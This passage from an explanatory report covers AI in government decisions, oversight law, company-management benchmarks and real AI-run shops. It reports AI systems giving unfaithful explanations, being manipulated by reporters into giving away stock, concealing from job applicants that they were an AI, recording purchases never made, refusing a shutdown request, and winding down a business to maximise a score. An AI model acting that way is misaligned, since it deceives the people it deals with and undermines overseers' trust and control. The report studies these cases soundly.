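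Once the false claims have moved to €9,900, where the agency does not audit them, its audit files contain no fraud, and a model trained only on those files would predict no fraud. Auditing a random sample of all claims corrects this if the sample is large enough. Two per cent of 1,100 claims is 22 audits, which would catch about two false claims, too few to learn much from. An agency with 110,000 claims would catch about 200 at the same audit rate.

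Random audits can also deter. If the fine is k times the overpayment and the chance of an audit is p, cheating stops paying when

p > 1/(1 + k).

With a fine of four times the overpayment, the agency has to audit a little over 20% of claims, which costs about €22,000 and does better than even the €5,100 line. But this works only if nobody can predict which claims will be audited, claimants know the chance of an audit, the auditors can establish the truth, and the agency can collect the fine. It also punishes honest mistakes severely unless the agency can distinguish them from fraud.

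Some reactions to a rule are beneficial. If landlords repair damp because inspectors look for it, the rule is working. An experienced auditor would have foreseen the €9,900 claims without any data, and a model with good general knowledge of people might have too. This difficulty is therefore more a limit of learning from records alone than of AI in general.

### No dataset contains the public's aim

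Suppose the council has money for one of three projects and three members vote on it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Repair damp flats | Build new flats | Raise rent support |
| Member B | Build new flats | Raise rent support | Repair damp flats |
| Member C | Raise rent support | Repair damp flats | Build new flats |

Suppose three council members must choose between repairs, building and rent support. A ranks them in that order. B prefers building, then rent support, then repairs, and C prefers rent support, then repairs, then building. Repairs beat building by two votes to one, building beats rent support by two to one, and rent support beats repairs by two to one, so whatever the council chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the council votes on two projects first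 and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

The table already gives each member's full ranking of the projects, so collecting more rankings would not help a model. Each project has one first place, one second and one third. Any procedure that treats the members alike and the projects alike must therefore declare a tie. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences always decide the result.

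A model could use data on how strongly the members feel as well as how they rank the projects. Perhaps repairs would disappoint C only slightly but infuriate B. Somebody then has to decide how to weigh B's fury against C's disappointment, and members who know that intensity counts have a reason to exaggerate.

Voting cycles are uncommon. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. But members can disagree without a cycle. Two might want new flats and outvote a third who represents tenants with mould in their bedrooms, and a record of the vote doesn't settle whether the majority should get its way.

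Human governments have never solved this problem, but they work around it with procedures such as elections, fixed agendas and coalition bargains, which produce decisions that the losers usually accept. An AI system could work within the same procedures. The council would choose repairs under its own rules, and the system would carry them out, as the housing director is supposed to do now.

This answers much of the objection, but it works less well the vaguer the instruction is. "Repair the worst flats first" leaves unclear whether a mildly damp flat with a baby in it comes before a very damp one with a healthy adult. Forty inspectors would settle this in slightly different ways and argue about it. A single model might settle it the same way in every case before any councillor noticed there was a choice. It could instead list such choices and send them back to the council, if someone has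 instructed it to and the councillors have time to read the list.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

A government can stop a family's rent support without their agreement, and the usual argument for human accountability starts from this power. The family should get the reasons for the decision, because otherwise they can't tell whether it is wrong. They also need to be able to appeal to someone with the authority to change it. If an official keeps making such decisions badly, the public must be able to remove her, and the prospect of losing her post gives her a reason to take care. A department can switch a model off, but that prospect doesn't give the model the same reason to take care, because it has no post to lose.

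More data would not help with most of these problems, although better models might get better at giving reasons. Language models write fluent explanations, but these may not describe what produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this using example questions arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models tested then chose "(A)" more often, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Officials also rationalise their decisions, but a court can question them under oath.

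In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning, even to decide cases, within existing legal doctrines. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what she stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. If an algorithm makes fewer errors than officials do, that counts in its favour. An agency could give reasons by explaining what it designed the algorithm to achieve, what data it used and how it tested the results. The officials who adopted the algorithm would remain answerable for it.

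Coglianese and Alicia Lai added in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that algorithms should be compared with actual officials, who get tired, forget things and have prejudices. Officials' decisions can also vary widely. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag's study of US asylum decisions, *Refugee Roulette* (2007), found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of being granted asylum before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Having a human judge who could give reasons does not seem to have made this difference fair.

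The disagreement is about what counts as a reason. An agency can justify adopting a model by showing that it was right in 97% of test cases, but the family still doesn't learn which fact about them was decisive, so they can't correct that fact if it's wrong. Coglianese's case is therefore stronger where the agency can also identify the decisive facts, as it can with a simple formula. Uniformity also has drawbacks, because a wrong rule in software, like the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, can harm everyone it applies to, whereas a biased judge harms the people who come before him. But uniformity also means that someone with authority who finds the error can correct it everywhere at once.

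Governments that use AI usually say that a human remains responsible. Enio Kaso, who built Albania's AI "minister" Diella, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that the system would help draft the terms of public contracts, set criteria for bidders and estimate a price limit. Responsibility would stay with the human who accepts its suggestions. This gives the public someone to blame, but it protects them from mistakes only if that person can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

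### What European law requires

Two EU laws require human involvement. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where a contract makes such a decision necessary, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An agency that wants to decide rent support automatically would normally need an authorising law.

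The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an agency could have someone sign every decision without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then call automation necessary simply because it had designed its service that way. She works for the digital rights group EDRi, which campaigns against the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed their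 negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summaries of that position in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) list no change to Article 22. In late November, negotiations still awaited the European Parliament's position, so the existing article remained in force.

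The other law is the EU's AI Act. Its Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Act doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a plain rent-support calculator falls outside it, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply.

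These oversight duties are not yet in force. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations originally due on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by the new date, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A city could therefore introduce a benefits model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before the Act's oversight duties applied, unless it significantly changed the design.

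### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Both laws assume that a person who reviews a machine's decision can improve it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes from the research that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. It also warns that requiring human review can make a flawed system look acceptable.

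The evidence on whether people catch a model's errors is mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information, which a caseworker who sees only a model's finished draft cannot do.

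Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In another of the experiments, with different participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer who did this would let through the errors that a discriminatory system is most likely to make.

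Better models may also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. In the housing department, the caseworker who signs 300 drafts a day would get three wrong ones a day if the model is right 99% of the time. At 99.9%, she would get one about every three days, and she may miss it because she has stopped checking the drafts.

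Agencies could measure how often human reviewers catch an AI system's errors. Employers of airport security staff insert images of fictitious weapons among the real X-ray scans and record how many the staff spot. A housing department could similarly add drafts with known errors to a caseworker's queue. If she caught one error in ten and never overturned a correct draft, her review would raise the system's accuracy from, for example, 99% to 99.1%.

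## Simulated companies with a model as chief executive

A simulated company can go bankrupt without harming anyone, whereas a city can't hand its housing department to an untested model for a year as an experiment. Researchers can also restart the simulation from the same position with a different model in charge, which lets them compare how models handle a long series of connected decisions. The results depend, however, on the rules that the designers wrote.

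One of the most detailed simulations is CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton University published in June 2026 and revised in July.

### How CEO-Bench works

The model runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription and starts with no customers and $1 million in cash. The model's score is the cash the company has left after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The model has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, paying for product development, renting computing capacity, ordering market research, negotiating with large customers and posting on a simulated social network. It can also search a database of 19 tables on subjects such as orders, subscriptions, payments and support tickets, and write programs to analyse the data.

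Potential customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and private standards. If C is the price of a plan, the customer accepts it when

perceived quality ≥ required quality at price C.

The quality a customer requires rises with the price. The quality they perceive depends on the product, breakdowns, slow support, usage limits and advertisements inside the product. Customers cancel if they find no acceptable plan on the day a bill is due. The model is not given the required or perceived quality, only indirect evidence such as who left and what people complain about.

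Growth works by multiplication. Leaving out several factors, the average number of new prospects in a group on a given day is

reputation × room left in the market × state of the economy × (advertising + referrals).

If the company's reputation halves, the same advertising brings in half as many people. If an agent saves money on customer support, its advertising may therefore stop paying for itself weeks later.

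Research projects take days or weeks, customers pay only on their billing dates, and economic figures come out late. Meanwhile, rivals launch better products, which raises customers' expectations. In the standard version, a rival can match 20% to 50% of NovaMind's general product improvements. Rivals catch up more slowly with improvements aimed at a single customer group.

Fixed rules produce almost all of these events, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the supplier and can reward unrealistic promises.

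### A week at NovaMind

At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes the model's record of its actions, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the model writes. The model starts the week by reading its notes, like the saxophone students in Patel's comparison.

On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers whose bills had come due that week by joining date and plan. About 85% of the roughly 16,000 customers it counted had cancelled. Among customers the model had labelled loyal, 71% of those on plan A had cancelled, compared with only 3% of those on plan B. Among those it had labelled marginal, everyone on plan A and about half of those on plan B had cancelled. The model used these rates to estimate the next week's subscription income at about $142,000.

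Such a program shows which customers are leaving but not why. To find out why, the model can read posts on the social network, though angry customers and large accounts post more than others. Suppose several posts praise a rival's new product. The model could cut the price of plan A, pay for improvements aimed at the customers who are leaving, or let them go and advertise to a different group. It might also have an offer from a large customer that is below the asking price. Large customers raise their offers each round but stop replying if the negotiation takes too many rounds. The model also has to make sure the company has enough computing capacity for the coming week, because overloading makes the service worse for all customers.

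Before the week ends, the model submits a forecast of how much cash it will have in four weeks and updates its notes. The simulator then runs the next seven days, drawing new prospects at random, billing customers, letting dissatisfied ones cancel and sometimes adding a breakdown or a rival's launch. A complete run repeats this cycle about 70 times.

### Most models lost the money

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows the July results, with models ranked by their best run.

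| Model (developer) | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs, out of 3 | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $12.63 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $11.31 million | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $2.40 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max (Alibaba) | $365,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | $75,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $71,000 | 1 | 414 |
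| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $64,000 | 1 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | $60,000 | 2 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $54,000 | 2 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | $44,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | $38,000 | 1 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $33,000 | 2 | 401 |
| GLM 5.1 (Zhipu AI) | bankrupt | 3 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | bankrupt | 3 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | bankrupt | 3 | 137 |
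| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | bankrupt | 3 | 36 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – | 500 |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting million. Three others never went bankrupt, but even the best of them, Qwen 3.7 Max, lost at least 63% of its money in every run.

Ranking models by their best run favours those that take large risks, but an owner who appointed one would get only one run. A strategy that makes $11 million one time in three and otherwise goes bankrupt has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of making $11 million at least once in three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's results look like this, because two of its three runs went bankrupt around day 190. If bankruptcies count as zero, it averaged $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5 averaged at least $4.2 million, so it would still come first.

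Three runs are also too few to estimate the risk of bankruptcy, because a model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving all three. Every run used the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events. The table therefore covers only one market, and the models might rank differently in another.

The June results were very different. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the same $15.76 million baseline that no model reached in July, when GPT-5.5 fell to $33,000. The difference could be due to changes to the experiment, chance or both. These figures alone aren't enough to tell, but either explanation is a reason not to rely on the exact ranking.

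Refusals also affected Fable 5's results in June. Chen and colleagues noted on their project page that one of its runs had stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 after a refusal, so the score partly reflected that model's output. The July paper reports three Fable 5 runs, one of which went bankrupt after about 385 days. It doesn't mention refusals, and it's unclear whether Opus 4.8 still handled some requests. Nobody seems to have published results for models released since August 2026.

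### The simple rule that beat them

The rule-based baseline charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one customer group, $200 a day on general product development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that same group. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all this spending until the balance recovers. Each week it adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It does no market research, ignores the social network and never negotiates.

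Chen and colleagues found this rule by trying 24 combinations of prices, customer groups, spending levels and cash limits. They ran each for the full 500 days on the same random seed as the models and kept the best. The rule also chose the most effective advertising channel for its customer group from the simulator's own table, which the models couldn't access.

The comparison shows that NovaMind could earn almost $15 million without clever adaptation and that no model earned as much. A fairer test of whether a simple rule chosen in advance would beat a language model would tune the rule on some random seeds and test it on others, without access to the hidden table.

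Chen and colleagues also estimate that a near-perfect strategy could finish with about $2.2 billion. They add up what all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices they would accept, subtract the costs and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers. They call the estimate a rough measure of the room for improvement and don't claim that anyone could achieve it. Because it relies on facts that the simulator hides from the models, some of the gap between the estimate and the models' results reflects missing information rather than poor judgement.

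The models' results have no human baseline, so the table doesn't show how far their failures reflect poor management rather than the difficulty of running NovaMind. Experienced founders might also go bankrupt in half their runs, or they might regularly make $50 million, which would make the models' failures look much more serious.

### What the better runs had in common

Researchers can also use the simulator's hidden table to check whether a model has learned something true about its market. A model that spread its advertising at random would put 20% of the money for each group into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in a larger share, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller one. The two stronger models also forecast their cash much more accurately in the first four weeks, when most of the companies were still in business. They used "if" more often in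 their notes, which Chen and colleagues count as a sign of planning, though this is a crude measure.

The models differed widely in how much of their development money they aimed at particular customer groups. Fable 5 aimed 88%, Opus 4.8 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25%, GLM 5.1 19% and Grok 4.20 11%. The baseline's daily budget works out at 97%. Targeting makes sense under the rules because rivals are slower to copy targeted improvements. But nobody told the models to spend this way and then compared the results, so it is unproven that targeting caused the success.

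Caution alone did not help much. Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with $71,000. Fable 5, in its best run, let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for growth, and kept revising its plan until late in the simulation.

The three profitable runs ended with very different companies. Fable 5 still had a modest customer base in the final week. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early, lost all of them in the middle of the simulation and was relying on its savings at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then wound its business down and had no customers by day 420. Winding down may have been sensible, since only cash on the last day counted, but a real owner would have been left with $11 million and no business. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which also applies to real organisations, where a housing director judged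 only by her cash balance could sell the flats.

### Shorter runs, weaker rivals and other harnesses

To test whether models failed because 500 days is too long for them to stay on course, Chen and colleagues told them to maximise their cash over 50 days. None finished above the starting balance, so the length of the run can't be the whole explanation. The result reflects less badly on the models than it might seem to, because in this business the costs come before the income. Fable 5 was also well below its starting balance on day 30 of the run in which it eventually made $12.63 million. A profit in 50 days may still be possible, since GPT-5.5 made one in the June version, according to The Decoder.

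Another test varied the strength of the competition, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 running the company each time. Weaker rivals generally made the task easier, and having no rivals made it much easier. This suggests that keeping up with a changing market is a large part of the difficulty, at least for that model. A company whose customers' expectations stayed the same would be much easier to hand over to a model.

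A CEO-Bench score depends on the harness as well as the model. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own simple harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in these products. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, are responsible, but they couldn't inspect all of the details. Two open-source harnesses had already proved too unreliable at managing context over such a long run.

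### Advisers who disagree

NovaMind's chief executive has no colleagues, whereas the housing director had to weigh conflicting advice about the old tower block. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the director's situation. The researchers, from Yale and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, also named their test CEO-Bench. The AI company Turing uses the same name for a third, unrelated test, so this report calls the Dai and Peng test the reallocation benchmark.

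In each of its 13 scenarios, the model is chief executive of a company with several business units and has to move money between them. It receives advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom has some private information. Its plan specifies which units should give up money, which should receive it, how much should move and why. A program scores the plan by fixed rules. It checks whether the plan is valid (for example, whether the amounts balance and stay within the limits), weighs the advice, takes account of earlier decisions and is suitably bold for the company's situation. Most scenarios allow several acceptable strategies.

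The five models were good at producing valid plans, and 60 of their 65 plans obeyed the hard constraints. They had more trouble deciding how much money to move. Every model scored lower on boldness than on the other three measures. The most common fault was moving too little money for the situation, which the program found in 21 plans.

In one scenario, company C3 had a promising unit in a fast-growing market, but the company was heavily in debt and had only enough cash for 8.2 months. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the budget into the unit. The finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm the lenders, and the technology chief said the unit couldn't absorb more than six percentage points without new infrastructure. In another scenario, company C7 had spent previous rounds building up a unit whose market then shrank by 35%. The obvious course was to take money out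 of the unit, though the operations chief warned against doing it too fast.

| Model | Share moved at C3 | Score | Share moved at C7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice at C3 and then did not change course at C7. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron were too cautious at C3 by the benchmark's standards but did best at C7, where the evidence clearly favoured one choice. Dai and colleagues criticise Haiku's C3 plan partly because it exceeded what the unit could absorb. Yet Gemma's plan also moved far more than six points into that unit and scored 82, while Nemotron's plan moved 6% and scored only 61. The scores seem to have depended more on what the designers considered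 a reasonable amount than on the adviser's warning, and another panel of managers might have chosen a different amount.

Dai and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. The models' average scores give this little support, since GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had the two highest scores both for weighing the advice and for suitable boldness. A trade-off could still exist within particular scenarios, but five models with one attempt at each scenario are not enough to establish it.

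The models were small or old by 2026 standards, although the paper calls them frontier models. Nemotron has 9 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models would do. This study had no human comparison either. Most importantly, the same model played all four advisers and made the decision, in a single pass. The advisers could disagree, but they couldn't argue back, form alliances or withhold embarrassing information. Much of the director's difficulty with the tower block would come from colleagues doing these things.

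### Clients who deceive

A chief executive also has to deal with dishonest people. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in charge of a simulated start-up for one year. Each model begins with $200,000, manages employees whose pay keeps rising and chooses which contracts to accept. Some clients are deceptive. According to AI-Radar's short summary of the experiment, also titled *YC-Bench*, they make up about 35% of clients and secretly increase the amount of work after the model has accepted the job.

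If 65% of clients are honest, an agent that takes ten contracts from clients chosen at random has only a 1.3% chance of all ten being honest (0.65 to the power of 10), so it has to learn and remember which clients to avoid. According to the developers' own page for Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, failure to recognise deceptive clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Another common mistake was working on too much at once.

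Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost about one eleventh as much to run. These averages over three random seeds are more reliable than the best runs in CEO-Bench, though three is still a small number.

The best predictor of success was how much a model used its scratchpad, a file of notes that was its only way to keep information after older material dropped out of its context. This is relevant to the dispute over whether looking things up can replace learning. A model that notes that a client cheated in March can turn him down in June, so stored notes may be enough for this kind of lesson. The correlation doesn't prove this, since stronger models may both take better notes and make better decisions. One could test it by giving a weak model a strong model's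 notes and seeing whether it stops going bankrupt.

### From simulated companies to real ones

Similar models performed very differently in the two company simulations. GLM-5 multiplied its money sixfold in YC-Bench, while its successor GLM 5.1 went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than GLM-5 in YC-Bench, but Opus 4.7 lost 93% of its cash in its best CEO-Bench run. NovaMind, the company in CEO-Bench, is probably harder to run, since it is unlikely that both model families became much worse at management within months. A profit or a bankruptcy in one simulation is therefore poor evidence of whether a model could run other companies. Comparisons between models in the same simulation are more reliable, if there are enough runs.

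A model that fails at CEO-Bench wouldn't necessarily fail at running a real company, because the simulation is harder in some ways, although it is simpler in important others. It reduces the product to a single quality score and, to keep the cost of a run manageable, leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors. But a real chief executive can phone a customer who is about to leave, or ask an experienced colleague whether sales always dip in August. She also has more than a file of notes to remember last week by. The models' knowledge of real markets may also mislead them where NovaMind's rules differ from how customers actually behave.

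Success would be hard to interpret too, because the model is given its goal. A future model that made $100 million at NovaMind would have shown that it can infer hidden preferences, invest ahead of demand and adjust when rivals improve. These skills are useful in any organisation, but they wouldn't help the council judge whether the model had struck an acceptable balance between fixing damp flats and shortening the waiting list.

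Researchers could find out how well the scores predict performance in a real business by testing the same models in a simulation and in a real business, such as the small office shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's Project Vend, and checking whether the ranking stays the same. They would have to do this before developers began training models on the simulations. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so a developer could let a model practise running NovaMind thousands of times. The model would learn which customers to pursue and how quickly rivals copy an improvement, and its score would rise even if it had learned nothing that applies elsewhere. To detect this, researchers would have to test the model on a company with different rules, because changing the random seed would leave the rules the same.

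## Real shops and cafés managed by AI agents

Real businesses are a check on the simulations, because their customers, suppliers and officials don't follow rules that a researcher wrote. Since early 2025, AI agents have managed a few small businesses. Almost all the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up founded in 2023 that also built Vending-Bench. The company gives agents real money to trade with. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to the Associated Press.

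### The office shop that lost money

Project Vend began in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging app Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for its context. The customers were real, but Andon Labs' staff, who filled the fridge, also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

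The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that it would not hire Claudius for such a job. The largest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, and other employees then wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold many for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer told it about the fridge.

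Claudius also let customers talk it into discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees. When one employee pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The argument and the decision were both in the conversation, so missing information explains the return to discounts only if Claudius failed to record the decision in its notes.

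Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to the harness. It also suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

### Better records, compulsory checks and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and Andon Labs changed several things at once. They replaced the old model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They added a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. They also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

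Claudius also got a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

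The compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic than the ones Claudius used to promise. Anthropic remarks that it had rediscovered why bureaucracies have checklists. But the sales figures don't show how much the newer models contributed, because the tools and procedures changed during the same months and many customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

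Some employees moved on to other tricks. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price rose above the fixed price, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell below, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan.

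The chief executive nearly lost its post during a vote on what to call it. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed a colleague who claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

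### Customers who set out to cheat

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The agent also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

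Few shops serve only people who are trying to trick them, so we can learn little about ordinary trade from the bankruptcy. It is more worrying for a benefits agency, where a minority of claimants do lie and can tell others what worked. A caseworker who believes a false story loses one payment, but if every office uses the same model, the same story may work in all of them.

By mid-2026 a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, was harder to trick. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that presented a request as official. It was less good at managing the orders. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't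 made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.

One of the journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal may have been correct, since a customer shouldn't be able to close a shop by asking. A more important test is whether it would obey the same instruction from its owner.

### A boutique in San Francisco

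In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells candles, books, snacks and art prints. The manager is Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. Observer reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI, on the grounds that doing so would put off good candidates. According to SFist (2026), it also failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

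The shop soon ran at a loss. Luna estimated in the spring that it cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer. Reports of the total loss after four months differ. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report and a study by Andon Labs, puts it at $62,000. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800.

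Luna's estimate of a $6,300 to $8,300 monthly shortfall fits the smaller figure better. Over four months, that shortfall comes to between $25,000 and $33,000. Adding the roughly $13,000 that Accounting Today reported the shop had already lost by April gives a total of about $38,000 to $46,000. The remaining balance is also so close to $62,000 that someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. But the two reports may have counted different costs, and the shop was losing money by either figure.

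Luna was an unusually lenient employer. Entrepreneur reports that it excused all 27 late arrivals, with replies such as "no worries", and approved every request for time off. Seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog's summary of Andon Labs' study of the boutique and a Stockholm café. One employee told the New York Times that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but that it forgot things and she had to "boss the boss".

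### A café in Stockholm

The café opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) describes Mona as working in cycles of about 30 minutes, in which it becomes active, answers emails, makes decisions and goes dormant again. Two baristas make the coffee and serve the customers.

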